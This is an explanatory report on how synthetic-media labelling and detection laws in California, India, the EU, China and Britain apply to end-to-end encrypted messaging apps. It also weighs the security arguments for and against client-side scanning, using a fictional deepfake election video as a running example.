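# Enforcing synthetic media rules in encrypted messaging without breaking encryption

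## What encryption hides and how synthetic media can be identified

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that AI has generated or substantially altered. Laws in several countries now require the makers of AI tools, and some of the platforms that carry their output, to mark, label or remove such material. A platform can label or remove a file only if it can examine it. A messaging service that uses end-to-end encryption cannot, because only the sender's and recipients' devices can read the messages. Many popular messaging apps use this encryption by default. Lawmakers therefore have to work out which synthetic media rules they can enforce on such services, and how much enforcement would weaken security.

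Deciding how much alteration makes a file synthetic requires some judgement. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey of technical methods by the US standards agency, focuses on changes that meaningfully affect how people interpret the content. That would leave out, for instance, the sharpening a phone camera applies to every picture.

### False, unlawful and AI-generated content

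Suppose that a few days before an election, someone uses an AI tool to make a video of a parliamentary candidate announcing her withdrawal and posts it to an encrypted group of 300 people. The candidate has made no such announcement, and the video may be unlawful, depending on the country.

A video often fits some of these descriptions but not others. The candidate's own campaign might use the same tool to translate a real speech of hers into a second language, and the result would be AI-generated but not false. A rival might circulate a genuine recording of her withdrawal from an earlier race as if it were yesterday's news, which would be false but involve no AI. NIST notes more generally that much synthetic content does no harm and that authentic content can mislead. Whether a video is unlawful can depend on facts that no file contains, such as whether the person shown agreed to it. In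 *Outside Looking In*, a study for the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, Kamara, Knodel and colleagues (2021) also distinguish illegal content from content that only breaks a company's rules, and argue that courts should decide what is illegal before the law forces anyone to take it down.

An "AI-generated" label describes only how a video was made, and even an accurate label can mislead. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes a real photograph to which someone has made one trivial edit with an AI tool. The file then carries a correct record that AI altered it, and a viewer who sees only the label may dismiss the photograph as fake.

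### The path of an encrypted message

Most internet traffic is encrypted, but often only as far as a company's server. When a browser sends a video to a social network, the network's server holds the decryption key, so the company can examine the file. In an end-to-end encrypted system, as Kamara and colleagues define it, only the sender and the authorised recipients know the keys, and the companies that route, store or back up the data do not. *SoK*, a 2023 review by Scheffler and Mayer of research on moderating encrypted content, states the requirements more formally. The channel's operator must be unable to tell the encrypted content from random data, a recipient must be able to tell whether anyone has altered the message on the way, and the two ends must be able to confirm each other's identity.

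The 300 phones need encryption keys before they can exchange the candidate video. *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture*, by Beurdouche, Rescorla and colleagues, describes how phones get these keys under an open standard for encrypted groups. Each phone leaves some public keys with the delivery server. When a member adds a newcomer, the member's phone fetches the newcomer's public keys and uses them to encrypt the secret information the newcomer's phone needs to join. The server passes this information on but cannot decrypt it. All members then share a group secret, from which their phones derive a new key for every message. WhatsApp uses a different protocol, Signal's, but its server also relays data it cannot decrypt. According to WhatsApp's *About end-to-end encryption*, encryption and decryption take place entirely on the user's device. WhatsApp's white paper on the system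 (2016) lists group chats, images and videos among the things the encryption covers.

The sender's phone holds the video in readable form. The app encrypts it there and uploads a block of data that looks like noise. The server can measure the block and forward it, but cannot distinguish it from any other block of the same length. Each of the 299 other phones decrypts it, checks that it came unaltered from a member of the group, and plays it. Messaging apps tend to keep decrypted messages, so a readable copy usually stays on each phone, but none exists between the phones. Beurdouche and colleagues say that even an attacker who has completely taken over the delivery server should be unable to read messages or insert one that the members' apps would accept. Forward secrecy also prevents the company from storing the encrypted traffic and decrypting it later with stolen keys, provided that the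 phones delete each key after use.

The service still learns a good deal from a message's metadata, such as who sent it, to whom and when. A phone reveals its internet address when it connects to the server. The service can also see the size of an upload, unless the app pads it, and a large upload is unlikely to be a line of text. In many large groups, the sender uploads a message once and the server copies it to everyone, so in a group of 300 the service learns that one account sent the same item to 299 others. The service may also keep the membership list. King's College London's *WhatsApp still vulnerable to security flaws discovered almost a decade ago* explains that a WhatsApp user who wants to add someone to a group sends a request to the company's server, which then designates the new member and informs the rest.

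Phone notifications also reveal which devices received something and when, both to the messaging service and to the company that runs the phone's notification system. To wake the recipient's app, the service uses a push token, an identifier for one app on one device, which it shares with that company. Beurdouche and colleagues point out that an authority can often connect a token to a real name, through a cloud account or a credit card, by making one legal request to each company.

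So the service could tell which account posted a large file to the group at a given minute and who was in the group at the time, but not whether the file was a video or showed a candidate. If the app encrypts the clip again when a member forwards it to a second group, the service cannot tell from the encrypted content that both groups received the same clip.

### Four ways to recognise synthetic media

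**Matching against a list.** The oldest method looks for items that somebody has already identified. In the early 2000s the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children began collecting fingerprints, or hashes, of known child sexual abuse images, and online services still search for such images mainly this way. A program computes a short string from the file and looks it up in the list. With a cryptographic hash, the string changes completely if a single pixel changes, so the method finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the image. Some perceptual hash functions divide the picture into squares, others describe it as a combination of waves, and others use a machine-learning model. Because perceptual hashing tolerates small differences, two different images can have the same or a matching fingerprint, which is called a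 hash collision.

A match shows that the item, or something very like it, is on the list, but not how the item was made, because a list can hold real photographs as well as generated ones. No list contains the candidate video on the day it appears, so the search finds nothing. If fact-checkers obtain a copy and add it the next day, later copies could match. A few seconds of it inside a longer video might still go undetected because, as Young and colleagues note, perceptual hashing cannot detect a shared component unless the two files are very similar overall.

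An **AI-content detector** is a trained model that estimates from the content alone whether AI generated it. It needs no list and no help from whoever built the generation tool. Young and colleagues therefore see it as a last resort for unmarked files and as the main defence against people who misuse open-source models, which anyone can run without adding marks. A detector could examine the candidate video the first time anybody sent it.

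A detector's result is an estimate, not a record of what happened. It may suggest which model produced the file, but not who made it or why. A detector that works well would also flag the campaign's honest translation of the real speech. The distinction between recorded and generated files is also becoming less clear, because more files mix the two and phones retouch pictures without their owners noticing. Telling a cosmetic change from one that alters the meaning is harder than telling generated pixels from recorded ones.

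**Watermarks.** A watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels or sound of a file that a matching detector can read. The generation tool inserts it by changing the content very slightly. Since the signal is part of the picture itself, it can survive some treatments that strip away everything attached to the file. It has room for little information: perhaps only the fact that a certain tool was involved, or an identifying number that points to a fuller record elsewhere. (Visible logos and captions are also called watermarks, but people can crop or paint them out, and can just as easily add them to files where they do not belong.)

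A watermark shows that a cooperating tool marked the file, unless somebody has forged the mark. Its absence shows very little, because the maker may have used a tool that adds none, or may have removed the mark. If the company behind the tool that made the candidate video uses watermarks, a phone could find the mark only with that company's detector. Companies have reason to be careful with these detectors, because people who can query one freely may learn how to forge or erase the signal. A detector on 300 phones is harder to guard than one on the company's own servers.

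**Signed metadata.** Provenance data, stored in a file or alongside it, records how the file was made or edited and with what tool or device. Cameras have long written such notes into photographs, but anyone can change them. Content Credentials are cryptographically signed provenance metadata in the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The tool or camera writes a statement about the file, adds a hash of the content, and signs both. To check the credentials, a program confirms that the signature is valid and belongs to a signer on a trusted list, then recomputes the hash from the file and compares it with the signed one.

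If every check passes, the viewer knows who signed the statement and that nobody has changed the statement or the file since. Whether to believe the statement depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer, and Young and colleagues stress that valid credentials do not prove the content true. Credentials are also easy to lose, because a screenshot does not include them and some social media sites remove them at upload. A messaging app that compresses a video before sending it changes the content, so the original hash no longer matches.

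In the running case, a phone in the group could show that a named company's tool generated the video on a certain date, provided that the tool signed it and the file arrived intact. If the maker filmed the video off a screen, the phone would have no credentials to show. The candidate could sign her real videos to help people recognise them, but this would not show that an unsigned video is fake, since most genuine recordings also lack credentials.

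Young and colleagues recommend combining the last two methods. The watermark holds a number that leads to a stored copy of the signed record, so a checker can recover the record after someone has stripped it from the file. But on an encrypted service, the recipient's phone must contact whoever stores the record to fetch it, and an ordinary request would reveal which item the request concerns.

### Where a check could run

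Synthetic media rules can be enforced earliest at the tool that generates the media. A company that runs such a tool on its own servers has the unencrypted video before it reaches any messaging app, so it can watermark and sign the video without weakening encryption. It can also refuse to make the video. These controls don't constrain someone who runs an open-source model at home.

The next opportunity to check the file is on the sender's phone, just before the app encrypts it. The later opportunities are on the server and then on the recipients' phones, after they decrypt it. On the sender's or recipients' phones, the app could search a list, run a detector, look for a watermark or read the credentials.

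The server has only the encrypted block, and none of the four methods works on that. Scheffler and Mayer argue that having each phone send a hash of every item, for the company to check against its list, is incompatible with end-to-end encryption even though the company wouldn't receive the pictures. The company could compute the hash of any picture (they give the example of a divisive political meme) and find out who was sending it. With the candidate video, it could list everyone who had shared the clip, including people who shared it to say it was fake. Cryptographers have designed protocols in which the server learns only about items that match a list, but the check still begins on the device, because the sender's phone must first prepare a special token from the readable file.

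Client-side scanning checks content on the user's own device, before encryption or after decryption, against a list or a model, usually to block or report a match. If the device shows the result only to its user, the check is a local warning. A spam filter that runs on the recipient's phone and moves suspect messages to a separate folder is private in the same way. Scheffler and Mayer call this "full client privacy", because the company learns nothing it would not have learned anyway. They use "partial client privacy" for a system that discloses matching items to a third party and keeps everything else confidential. Some researchers and civil society groups say that a service that discloses matches is no longer end-to-end encrypted.

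A check's effectiveness also depends on whose phone runs it. The person who made the candidate video has a reason to defeat a check on their own phone, but most of the other 299 members do not and might welcome a warning. If the sender and recipient both want to avoid the check, the sender can encrypt the file before giving it to the app. Scheffler and Mayer consider it impossible to stop a pair who are skilled and determined enough from doing this.

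## What the laws ask of private messaging services

A synthetic media law can bind the company whose tool made a file, the person who shares it, or the service that carries it. The toolmaker can comply before the file is encrypted, but duties on the service are harder to apply. California's law is the clearest example of such duties because it explicitly mentions messaging services.

### California's "mass messaging platforms"

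The California AI Transparency Act of 2024 (SB 942) at first applied only to makers of AI generation tools. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) extended it to "large online platforms", whose duties begin on 1 January 2027. On 30 September 2026 the governor signed AB 2713, which rewrote the platform duties, and SB 1000, which changed several definitions and most of the rules for toolmakers.

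The text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026) keeps the 2025 definition of a large online platform. The definition lists social media platforms, file-sharing services, mass messaging platforms and stand-alone search engines, with "public-facing" before the first item. It covers those that distribute content to people who did not help create it and that had more than two million unique monthly users during the preceding 12 months. A mass messaging platform is a direct messaging platform that lets users send content to more than 100 people simultaneously. Neither definition has an exception for encryption.

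The candidate video went to a group of 300, so the app that carried it meets the 100-person test. The test depends on how many recipients the app allows, not on the size of a particular conversation. The duties cover all content "distributed on" the platform, so they seem to apply equally when a member forwards the video to one friend. An app that capped its groups and broadcast lists at 100 recipients would fall outside the law, however many users it had.

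The term "public-facing" might narrow the Act's scope, but the Act does not define it. If it applies only to social media platforms, the words next to it, it does not affect messaging. If it applies to the whole list, an app that anyone can download and join is still public-facing in the ordinary sense, unlike a tool that an employer runs for its staff. A messaging company could argue that private chats are not public-facing, but that reading would leave "mass messaging platform" with almost nothing to cover, since the Act defines such a platform as a *direct* messaging service. An encrypted app with large groups is probably covered.

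#### The duties, applied to the candidate video

The final text of the platform duties, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), requires a platform to detect whether content has provenance data "embedded into, attached to, or otherwise associated with" it. SB 1000 limits provenance data to formats that comply or interoperate with the widely adopted specifications of an established standards body. Content Credentials are the obvious candidate. The company therefore doesn't need an AI-content detector or have to decide whether the video is false. If the maker used an open-source model that adds no marks, the app has no provenance data to detect.

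The messaging company's server cannot do the detection because it holds only the encrypted block. But the Act does not specify where detection must happen. The app on each member's phone could read the credentials after decrypting the video and show the result to that member alone, as a local warning. On this reading, the duty is compatible with end-to-end encryption.

The 2025 text covered only data embedded in a file or attached to it. The added phrase "otherwise associated with" could also cover the separately stored records that Young and colleagues recommend, which would raise the privacy problem of fetching them. The drafting history favours a narrower reading. *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of AB 2713, includes the phrase among the proposed amendments but not in its list of substantive changes, so the committee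 apparently regarded it as a minor wording change.

The app must reliably disclose whether the data identifies the video as AI-generated, substantially altered by AI, or captured by a camera or similar device. It must also name the tool or device and show whether the file has a digital signature. For example, members of the group might see that a certain company's tool generated the clip.

The company can let users inspect the provenance data by displaying it in the app, linking to a website that displays it, or offering it as a download. Displaying it in the app keeps the whole exchange on the phone. With a link, the website's operator could learn that someone at a certain internet address was looking at the record. The download option once covered the video itself, but copyright owners complained that this would help pirates, so the legislature limited it to the provenance data, in a format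 that people cannot easily attach to unrelated content.

To the extent technically feasible, a platform must not "knowingly strip" provenance data or digital signatures from content that users upload, distribute or download. The duty covers only data that cannot reasonably be linked to a particular user, and platforms need not keep or display personal information. Because AB 2713 added downloads, the duty would also apply when a member saves the candidate video from the chat.

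This is the hardest duty to apply to an encrypted app. The server never alters the video, but the company's software on the sender's phone may compress it and drop the metadata. The company presumably knows how its software treats metadata in general, but it cannot know that the software removed a record from a particular clip. The Act does not specify which kind of knowledge counts. It also does not address an app that keeps the credentials but compresses the picture, so that the signed hash no longer matches.

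An official could investigate either problem without reading anyone's messages, by sending a signed file through the app and examining the copy that arrives. The state attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. At one violation a day, a year of non-compliance would cost about $1.8 million.

#### How the legislature narrowed the bill

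Earlier versions of the bill covered far more messaging services. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) describes the March 2025 text, which included any "messaging platform" above the two-million-user threshold. It would have required platforms to retain any provenance data that came with a file and show users either the data or a notice that it existed. By July, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), the bill banned platforms from stripping provenance data, regardless of whether preserving it was feasible or what the company knew. It also banned them from retaining personal provenance data. An app that lost provenance data through routine compression would have had no obvious defence.

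The amendments of 5 September 2025 replaced "messaging platform" with "mass messaging platform", and added "knowingly", "to the extent technically feasible" and the reference to widely adopted specifications. The Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) describes them as clarifying the bill and narrowing its scope. It does not mention encryption, and neither does the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), which gives Instagram and X as its examples of large platforms. These documents do not explain the 100-person line. Legislators may have chosen it because a message to a large group resembles a public post.

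Industry opponents did not raise encryption either. In *Floor Alert* (2025), the trade group TechNet and its allies objected that standards such as C2PA's were still developing and that the state was adding duties before the 2024 law had taken effect. They also complained that the bill did not settle who is liable when someone later modifies content. That complaint applies directly to messaging, where a file may pass through an editing program, two phones and a second app before anyone notices that its credentials are gone.

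None of these duties would remove the candidate video from the group. California has passed two laws on election deepfakes. AB 2655 requires large platforms to remove or label certain election deepfakes in the four months before a vote, and AB 2839 prohibits distributing them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported in April 2026 that legal proceedings had blocked enforcement of both.

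#### When the chat app contains a generator

A messaging company takes on further duties if it builds an image or video generator into its app. SB 1000 removed the threshold of one million monthly users, according to *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The toolmaker rules now cover anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California, and they took effect immediately.

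Where technically feasible, the tool must place a hidden disclosure in everything it creates or alters beyond minor changes such as cropping or resizing. The disclosure gives the provider's name, the system and its version, the time, a unique identifier and whether the system created or altered the content. It must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. When a company licenses its model to a messaging service, the company must inform the service of these duties. If the company learns that the service has modified the model so that it no longer complies, the company has 72 hours to end the licence or demand a correction.

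Toolmakers must also offer a free tool that checks for their own disclosures. A member of the group who doubted the candidate video could upload it to that tool. The video would then leave the encrypted chat, but by that member's choice, and the Act restricts what personal information the toolmaker may keep. From January 2027, the law also bars websites that offer AI models for download from knowingly providing ones that add no disclosure.

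### India's duty to check before publication

India's rules go further, because large platforms must check what their users tell them. The country's technology ministry published a draft on 22 October 2025 and accepted comments only until 6 November, according to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates (2025). The final rules took effect on 20 February 2026. They apply to the candidate video because they cover audio and visual content that is artificially created or altered so that it appears real and depicts a person or event in a way viewers are likely to mistake for genuine.

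Vikaspedia, an Indian government information portal, describes the procedure in Rule 4(1A). A "significant social media intermediary", meaning a platform with a large user base in India, must have users declare whether content is synthetic before it lets them display, upload or publish it. The platform must then check the declaration using reasonable technical measures, including automated tools. If the declaration or the check shows that the content is synthetic, the platform must label it prominently.

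On an encrypted service, this check could run only on the sender's phone before encryption or on the recipients' phones after they receive the message. The rule requires the check before "upload", so checking on the recipients' phones would be too late. Reading credentials would not be enough, because someone who lies in the declaration can also remove the credentials. The app would probably need an AI-content detector, running on the phone of the person with the most reason to defeat it. This would be client-side scanning even if the app reported nothing to the company, because the result would determine how the app treated the message.

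Rule 4(1A) does not make clear whether it covers private messages. "Upload" is broad enough to include them, because an app uploads every attachment it sends. But "display" and "publish" suggest an audience, and the October draft described the platform's responsibility as ensuring that nobody *published* synthetic content without a declaration or label. According to Nishith Desai Associates, the ministry's explanatory note justified the draft by the misuse of deepfakes on social platforms. Unlike Rule 4(1A), the 2021 rule on tracing a message's originator expressly singles out messaging services. But the tracing rule also treats them as a kind of significant social media intermediary, so they have no general exemption.

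The better reading seems to be that the duty covers only published content, which would still include a public broadcast channel inside a messaging app. It is less certain whether the duty would cover a group of 300 people, particularly if anyone with a link can join.

A platform must remove unlawful material within three hours of a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised official. It has two hours to act on a complaint about nudity, impersonation or morphed images. If the candidate obtained an order, the messaging company could suspend the account that first posted the video, provided someone identified the account, but it could not search other chats for copies. The rules also provide for preserving evidence such as logs and, where the law requires it, disclosing a user's identity. An encrypted service can do both with the metadata it already holds. It can also send the warnings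 about misuse that platforms must give their users at least every three months.

Generation tools come under separate rules. An intermediary whose own systems generate media must prevent prohibited material and prominently label what it permits (Nishith Desai Associates, 2026). A chat app with a built-in image generator would therefore have to control and label the generator's output even if Rule 4(1A) did not cover private messages. ThePrint's *AI-assisted content for educational purpose, clarity exempt from synthetic labelling* (2026) reports the ministry's clarification that educational material, improvements to clarity and technical changes need no label if they misrepresent nothing. Whether the campaign's translated speech qualifies might depend on how much the tool altered the candidate's voice and lips.

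The draft met objections on several of these points. WITNESS's *Submission on the Draft amendments to IT Rules, 2021* (2025), from a human rights organisation that works with video, called for a framework based on rights. It proposed new wording for the definition of synthetic content, the provision on platform enforcement and the labelling and metadata requirements, and made a separate recommendation on the duties of the largest platforms. The government dropped one contested requirement, that visible labels cover at least a tenth of the picture, but kept the duty to verify declarations. A platform that neglects its due diligence risks losing its legal immunity for what users post, but under the rules it will not lose that immunity for removing content, even with automated tools. A cautious company therefore has a reason to check and remove too much.

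### The European Union and China

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides responsibility between "providers", who supply an AI system, and "deployers", who use one. Providers must mark synthetic output in a machine-readable format so that others can detect it, as far as technically feasible. Deployers must disclose that a deepfake is artificial, though the requirements are lighter for evidently artistic or satirical work. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes do not count as deployers.

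If a rival party's paid staff made the candidate video, they would have to disclose that it was artificial. A private supporter who made it for no professional purpose would not, although the company behind the tool would still have to mark it. The messaging service has no duty under Article 50 merely because it carries the file, but it would become a provider if it supplied its own AI generator.

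Maxwell (2026), in *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*, reports that the European transparency rules and California's rules for toolmakers both took effect at the start of August 2026. California had postponed its date to match the European one. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to give providers of tools already on the European market until 2 December to add the marks.

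A voluntary code of practice fills in the technical detail. Its first draft, published in December 2025, called for several layers of marking, including signed metadata and a hidden watermark, on the grounds that no single technique was good enough. The generation tool adds all of these marks, so the marking requires nothing of the encrypted channel.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, does regulate platforms that distribute content. Its preamble excludes private messaging between a finite number of people whom the sender determines, but includes public groups and open channels. A closed group of 300 therefore counts as private messaging under the Act, whereas in California its size helps to bring the whole app within the law.

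China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require services that distribute content to check a file's metadata for the hidden label that Chinese generation tools must insert. If the service finds the label, it must tell the public that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no label but the user declares the content synthetic, it must label the content as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the service detects other traces of generation, it must label the content as suspected AI-generated. The service must then add its own details to the metadata to record where the file has been.

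The measures refer to published content and to informing the public, which suggests that they cover posts rather than private chats. They also assume that the distributor can open the file. WeChat, the country's dominant messaging app, is not end-to-end encrypted, so its operator could run all of these checks on a server. An end-to-end encrypted service would have to run them on its users' phones, including the search for "traces", which would require a detector. It would also have to alter the metadata of the files it carried.

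### Scanning laws written for child abuse material

The strongest pressure to examine encrypted messages comes from laws on child sexual abuse rather than synthetic media. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation under which authorities could order a messaging service to search for child sexual abuse material and for adults grooming children. An order could cover new images as well as known ones, although a service can match only known images against a list. The proposal made no exception for end-to-end encryption, so an encrypted service under such an order would in practice have needed client-side scanning. The service would have sent its reports to a new EU centre.

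Both institutions that must approve the regulation retreated from this plan. In November 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position that excluded end-to-end encrypted communications and limited orders to users whom authorities had reason to suspect. The member states did not agree on their position until November 2025. It dropped mandatory detection orders and would make permanent a temporary exemption from EU privacy law that had let services scan voluntarily. It also called for a later review of whether mandatory detection was needed. Neither position would force an encrypted service to scan, but permission to scan combined with a general duty to reduce risk could still push a company to do so.

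In Britain, section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023 already allows the communications regulator, Ofcom, to issue a notice requiring a service to use accredited technology to find and remove child sexual abuse content, whether users share it publicly or privately. Ofcom can also require a company to make its best efforts to develop such technology. For terrorist content, Ofcom can require detection only in public communications. Before issuing a notice, Ofcom must obtain a report from a skilled person and conclude that the notice is necessary and proportionate. The technology must meet minimum accuracy standards approved by a government minister.

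The section has no exemption for encrypted services. Ministers told Parliament in September 2023 that Ofcom could issue a notice only where this was technically feasible, using technology accredited as detecting only abuse content. Critics pointed out that this assurance did not change the wording of the power.

These powers cover some synthetic media, but not the candidate video, which is political and contains no child abuse. British law treats a computer-generated image that looks like a photograph of child abuse in the same way as a photograph, and the EU's definition of abuse material includes realistic images. An AI-generated abuse image may therefore fall under two sets of rules. One requires the toolmaker to prevent or mark it, and the other would require a messaging service under a scanning order to find it.

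The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a newspaper report of boys who used "nudification" apps on photographs of their classmates and shared the results in group chats. A provenance label does little for the girls in those pictures, because the images are unlawful and harmful whether or not viewers know that AI made them. A list of known images doesn't help either until the new images are added to it. Extending a scanning order to cover new images would require a trained model that judges unfamiliar pictures, which is harder to do accurately than matching against a list. The EU negotiators' agreement of May 2026 instead added a ban on AI systems made to produce child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and this ban applies to the makers of the tools and does not affect encryption.

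## Security analyses of scanning on the user's device

A messaging service that cannot read users' files on its server can examine them only on the users' phones. The laws described above would lead to very different checks. California's law could result in a notice that one person sees, while a scanning order for child abuse material would result in a report to the authorities. Supporters point out that the phone still encrypts every message and the server still relays data it cannot decrypt. Critics reply that encryption protects little if software has already searched the message and reported what it found.

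### What counts as breaking the encryption

*How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI assistants inside encrypted apps, explains that confidentiality technically requires that outsiders learn nothing about a message's content, including derived facts such as its first letter or whether it contains a particular word. In the formal version, an attacker who knows the message's length cannot guess any function of its content appreciably better than at random. An AI-content detector computes such a function. Its output might be 1 for an AI-generated video and 0 for anything else. Under this definition, a phone that sends the messaging company only that 1 has disclosed information about the video's content, even though the company never receives the video.

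In *Important Note*, the security engineer Alec Muffett turns the same idea into a practical test of whether a feature leaks "even one bit of data" to anyone outside the conversation. A nudity warning that stays on a teenager's phone passes, while a system that logs a hash of every image with a central authority fails.

Muffett also asks whom the software serves and whether the user can avoid it. He calls a feature green if it directly serves the user, as a spell checker does. Amber features serve the platform, for example by looking for fraud in metadata. They must not compromise privacy, and users who dislike them can move to another app. Red features compromise privacy, or serve the state or a cause such as child protection, and users often cannot avoid them without inviting suspicion. An amber feature turns red when the law makes it compulsory.

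These criteria can give different answers. If California required every large messaging app to show a notice, the notice would leak nothing. But because it would exist to comply with a law, Muffett's wording, taken literally, would put it outside end-to-end encryption. That seems too strict, since requiring an app to show someone information on her own phone gives nobody else access to her messages. Compulsion still matters because users cannot escape a required feature if somebody later changes what it does.

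Knodel and colleagues regard processing that takes place entirely on the user's physical device as fully compatible with end-to-end encryption. But a large detector, particularly one for video, might need more computing power than a cheap phone has. A messaging company might then run it on a server inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that keeps data from the server's operator. Knodel and colleagues consider this a substantial improvement on ordinary cloud processing, but say that a service should not call it end-to-end encryption, because the protection comes from hardware, not cryptography. Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, could in principle keep the guarantee of end-to-end encryption, but they cite one company's estimate that running an average-sized language model this way costs about $5,000 per word.

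The same reasoning limits how a company could improve its detector. Private chats would be useful training data, but a shared model trained on them would be derived from the messages and might reveal parts of them to strangers. Even collecting statistics on how often a warning appears would use people's messages for a purpose they did not request.

No major app meets the strictest version of this standard. Many show previews of web links, for instance, which can reveal a little about a message to outsiders. Knodel and colleagues accept such small exceptions if users can switch them off. Levy and Robinson (2022), in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, would allow much more. Both worked for Britain's cyber security and intelligence agencies, though they say their paper does not represent government policy. They reject the "academic definition" for mass-market services, partly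 because many of these services already exploit their users' data for advertising. They also cite a survey of 9,410 adults in eight European countries, in which over 75% considered detecting child sexual abuse at least as important as personal privacy. Public support doesn't change what a scanner discloses, and it could be much lower for finding AI-generated videos.

### The case against scanning

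In *Bugs in our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) make a detailed security case against client-side scanning. The fourteen authors include the cryptography pioneers Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest. They published the paper two months after Apple announced a plan to check photos that iPhones back up to iCloud for known child abuse images. They found no design that would help the police substantially without unduly endangering law-abiding people.

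They first argue that each part client-side scanning adds to a phone gives attackers a new target. When a company scans on its servers, the list, the matching program and the results stay on its own computers. Client-side scanning puts at least part of the program on every phone, along with a list or model, a way to update them and usually a way to send results. A phone's owner can take the program apart to see how it works. A criminal or foreign state that gained control of the updates could reach a great many phones at once, and an abusive partner might receive alerts about someone's intimate pictures. Many phones are also poorly protected, because their makers stop fixing security flaws in models they no longer sell.

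The possible damage depends on where the scanner runs. A scanner inside one messaging app has roughly that app's access, and a determined user can switch to another app. A scanner in the operating system could watch every app, and an attacker who took it over could record passwords or turn on the microphone. *Preemptive Monitoring in End-to-end Encrypted Services* (2024), an assessment by the Internet Society, a non-profit that works for an open internet, notes that a compulsory scanner needs privileged access so that users cannot disable it. It also needs remote maintenance, and attackers could suppress its alerts or send false ones.

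In an early example of scanning on the user's device, China required a program called Green Dam on every PC sold in the country from 2009. It was supposedly a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. Bugs in the program let any website a user visited take control of the computer. Green Dam is the best real case that Abelson and colleagues have, and they argue much of the rest from general principles of secure design. The case is less informative about a small program that runs inside a messaging app and reads only signed metadata.

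Someone must also control the list or model. Messaging companies would get lists of abuse images from organisations such as NCMEC in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. Everyone whose phone carried the scanner would have to trust those organisations, their staff and their suppliers, as well as the company. Apple tried to reduce this dependence by accepting a hash only if child safety organisations in two jurisdictions had supplied it. Apple would learn of matches only after about 30 had occurred on one device. It would then use a second hash check and a human reviewer to look for mistakes.

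Abelson and colleagues answer that allied governments could submit the same hashes, and that Apple would have to keep refusing when the government of a large market demanded an exception. Apple had already moved its Chinese users' cloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company and removed a Russian opposition voting app from its store. It eventually dropped the scanning plan. According to Scheffler and Mayer, the academics who had independently designed a similar system that year were also reluctant to see it deployed.

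Users cannot easily check what such a list contains. Publishing abuse images is illegal, and publishing their hashes, or a model trained on them, could expose information about the victims and help people evade the check. Scheffler and Mayer describe the same conflict between keeping an operator's data secret and letting users verify what the scanner looks for. The program treats the hash of a protest photograph the same way as the hash of an abuse image, so whoever controls the list can make the system search for a new category of images without changing the program.

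Some ways of recognising synthetic media are easier to audit than others. The rules for reading Content Credentials and the list of trusted signers can be public, so outsiders can test whether an app follows them. A company could also publish an AI-content detector, but researchers would struggle to establish everything the model responds to, and people could use the published copy to practise evading it. Owners of watermark detectors have similar reasons to keep them secret.

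Small error rates also become a burden at the scale of messaging. The Internet Society calculates that errors in 0.01% of a billion messages would produce 100,000 extra alerts for people to review. Abelson and colleagues expect these errors to affect minorities more, since their pictures and languages may be scarce in the training data.

They go too far in saying that their analysis holds whoever receives the scanner's result, even if only the user sees a notice. A local warning can contain bugs, and someone still controls what triggers it, but their objection to mass searches without a warrant depends on someone else learning the result. They also distinguish client-side scanning from antivirus software, which inspects private files too, because antivirus software protects its user.

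### The case for scanning and its concessions

Levy and Robinson write only about child sexual abuse, and argue that the risks of a scanner depend on the service and the harm. An offender trading images with another offender will try to disable the scanner, but a child being groomed by an adult has no reason to. For the child, they propose a language model on the phone that warns when a conversation seems to be turning dangerous and encourages the child to report it to a moderator. If nothing leaves the phone without the child's agreement, this design passes Muffett's one-bit test. They would also consider letting the app report some things without asking, such as highly reliable matches with known abuse images, but that design fails the test.

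To guard against secret additions to the list, Levy and Robinson propose a single list, agreed among child protection organisations, with a short cryptographic value that anyone can see. One way to compute this value is with a Merkle tree. A program hashes the entries, combines and hashes the results, and repeats this until one value remains. If anyone changes an entry, the final value changes too, and any search that uses the altered list will fail. A government therefore could not secretly give the phones in one country a different list. But matching values confirm only that the lists are identical, so an independent auditor would have to check what the pictures show. Levy and Robinson acknowledge that the law is currently an obstacle to such audits, though they expect it to be easy to overcome.

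Several rounds of human review are meant to catch false matches. Usually a moderator at the company looks at the picture, then NCMEC does, and then a national police agency decides whether to act. If somebody had slipped a photograph of a cat into the list used for matching, the moderator would presumably notice, but only after a stranger had seen a user's private picture.

Levy and Robinson also doubt that scanning code is unusually dangerous. The company's own engineers would write and update it along with the rest of the app. The makers of operating systems and antivirus software already have more power over a phone than a messaging app would, and people tolerate that risk.

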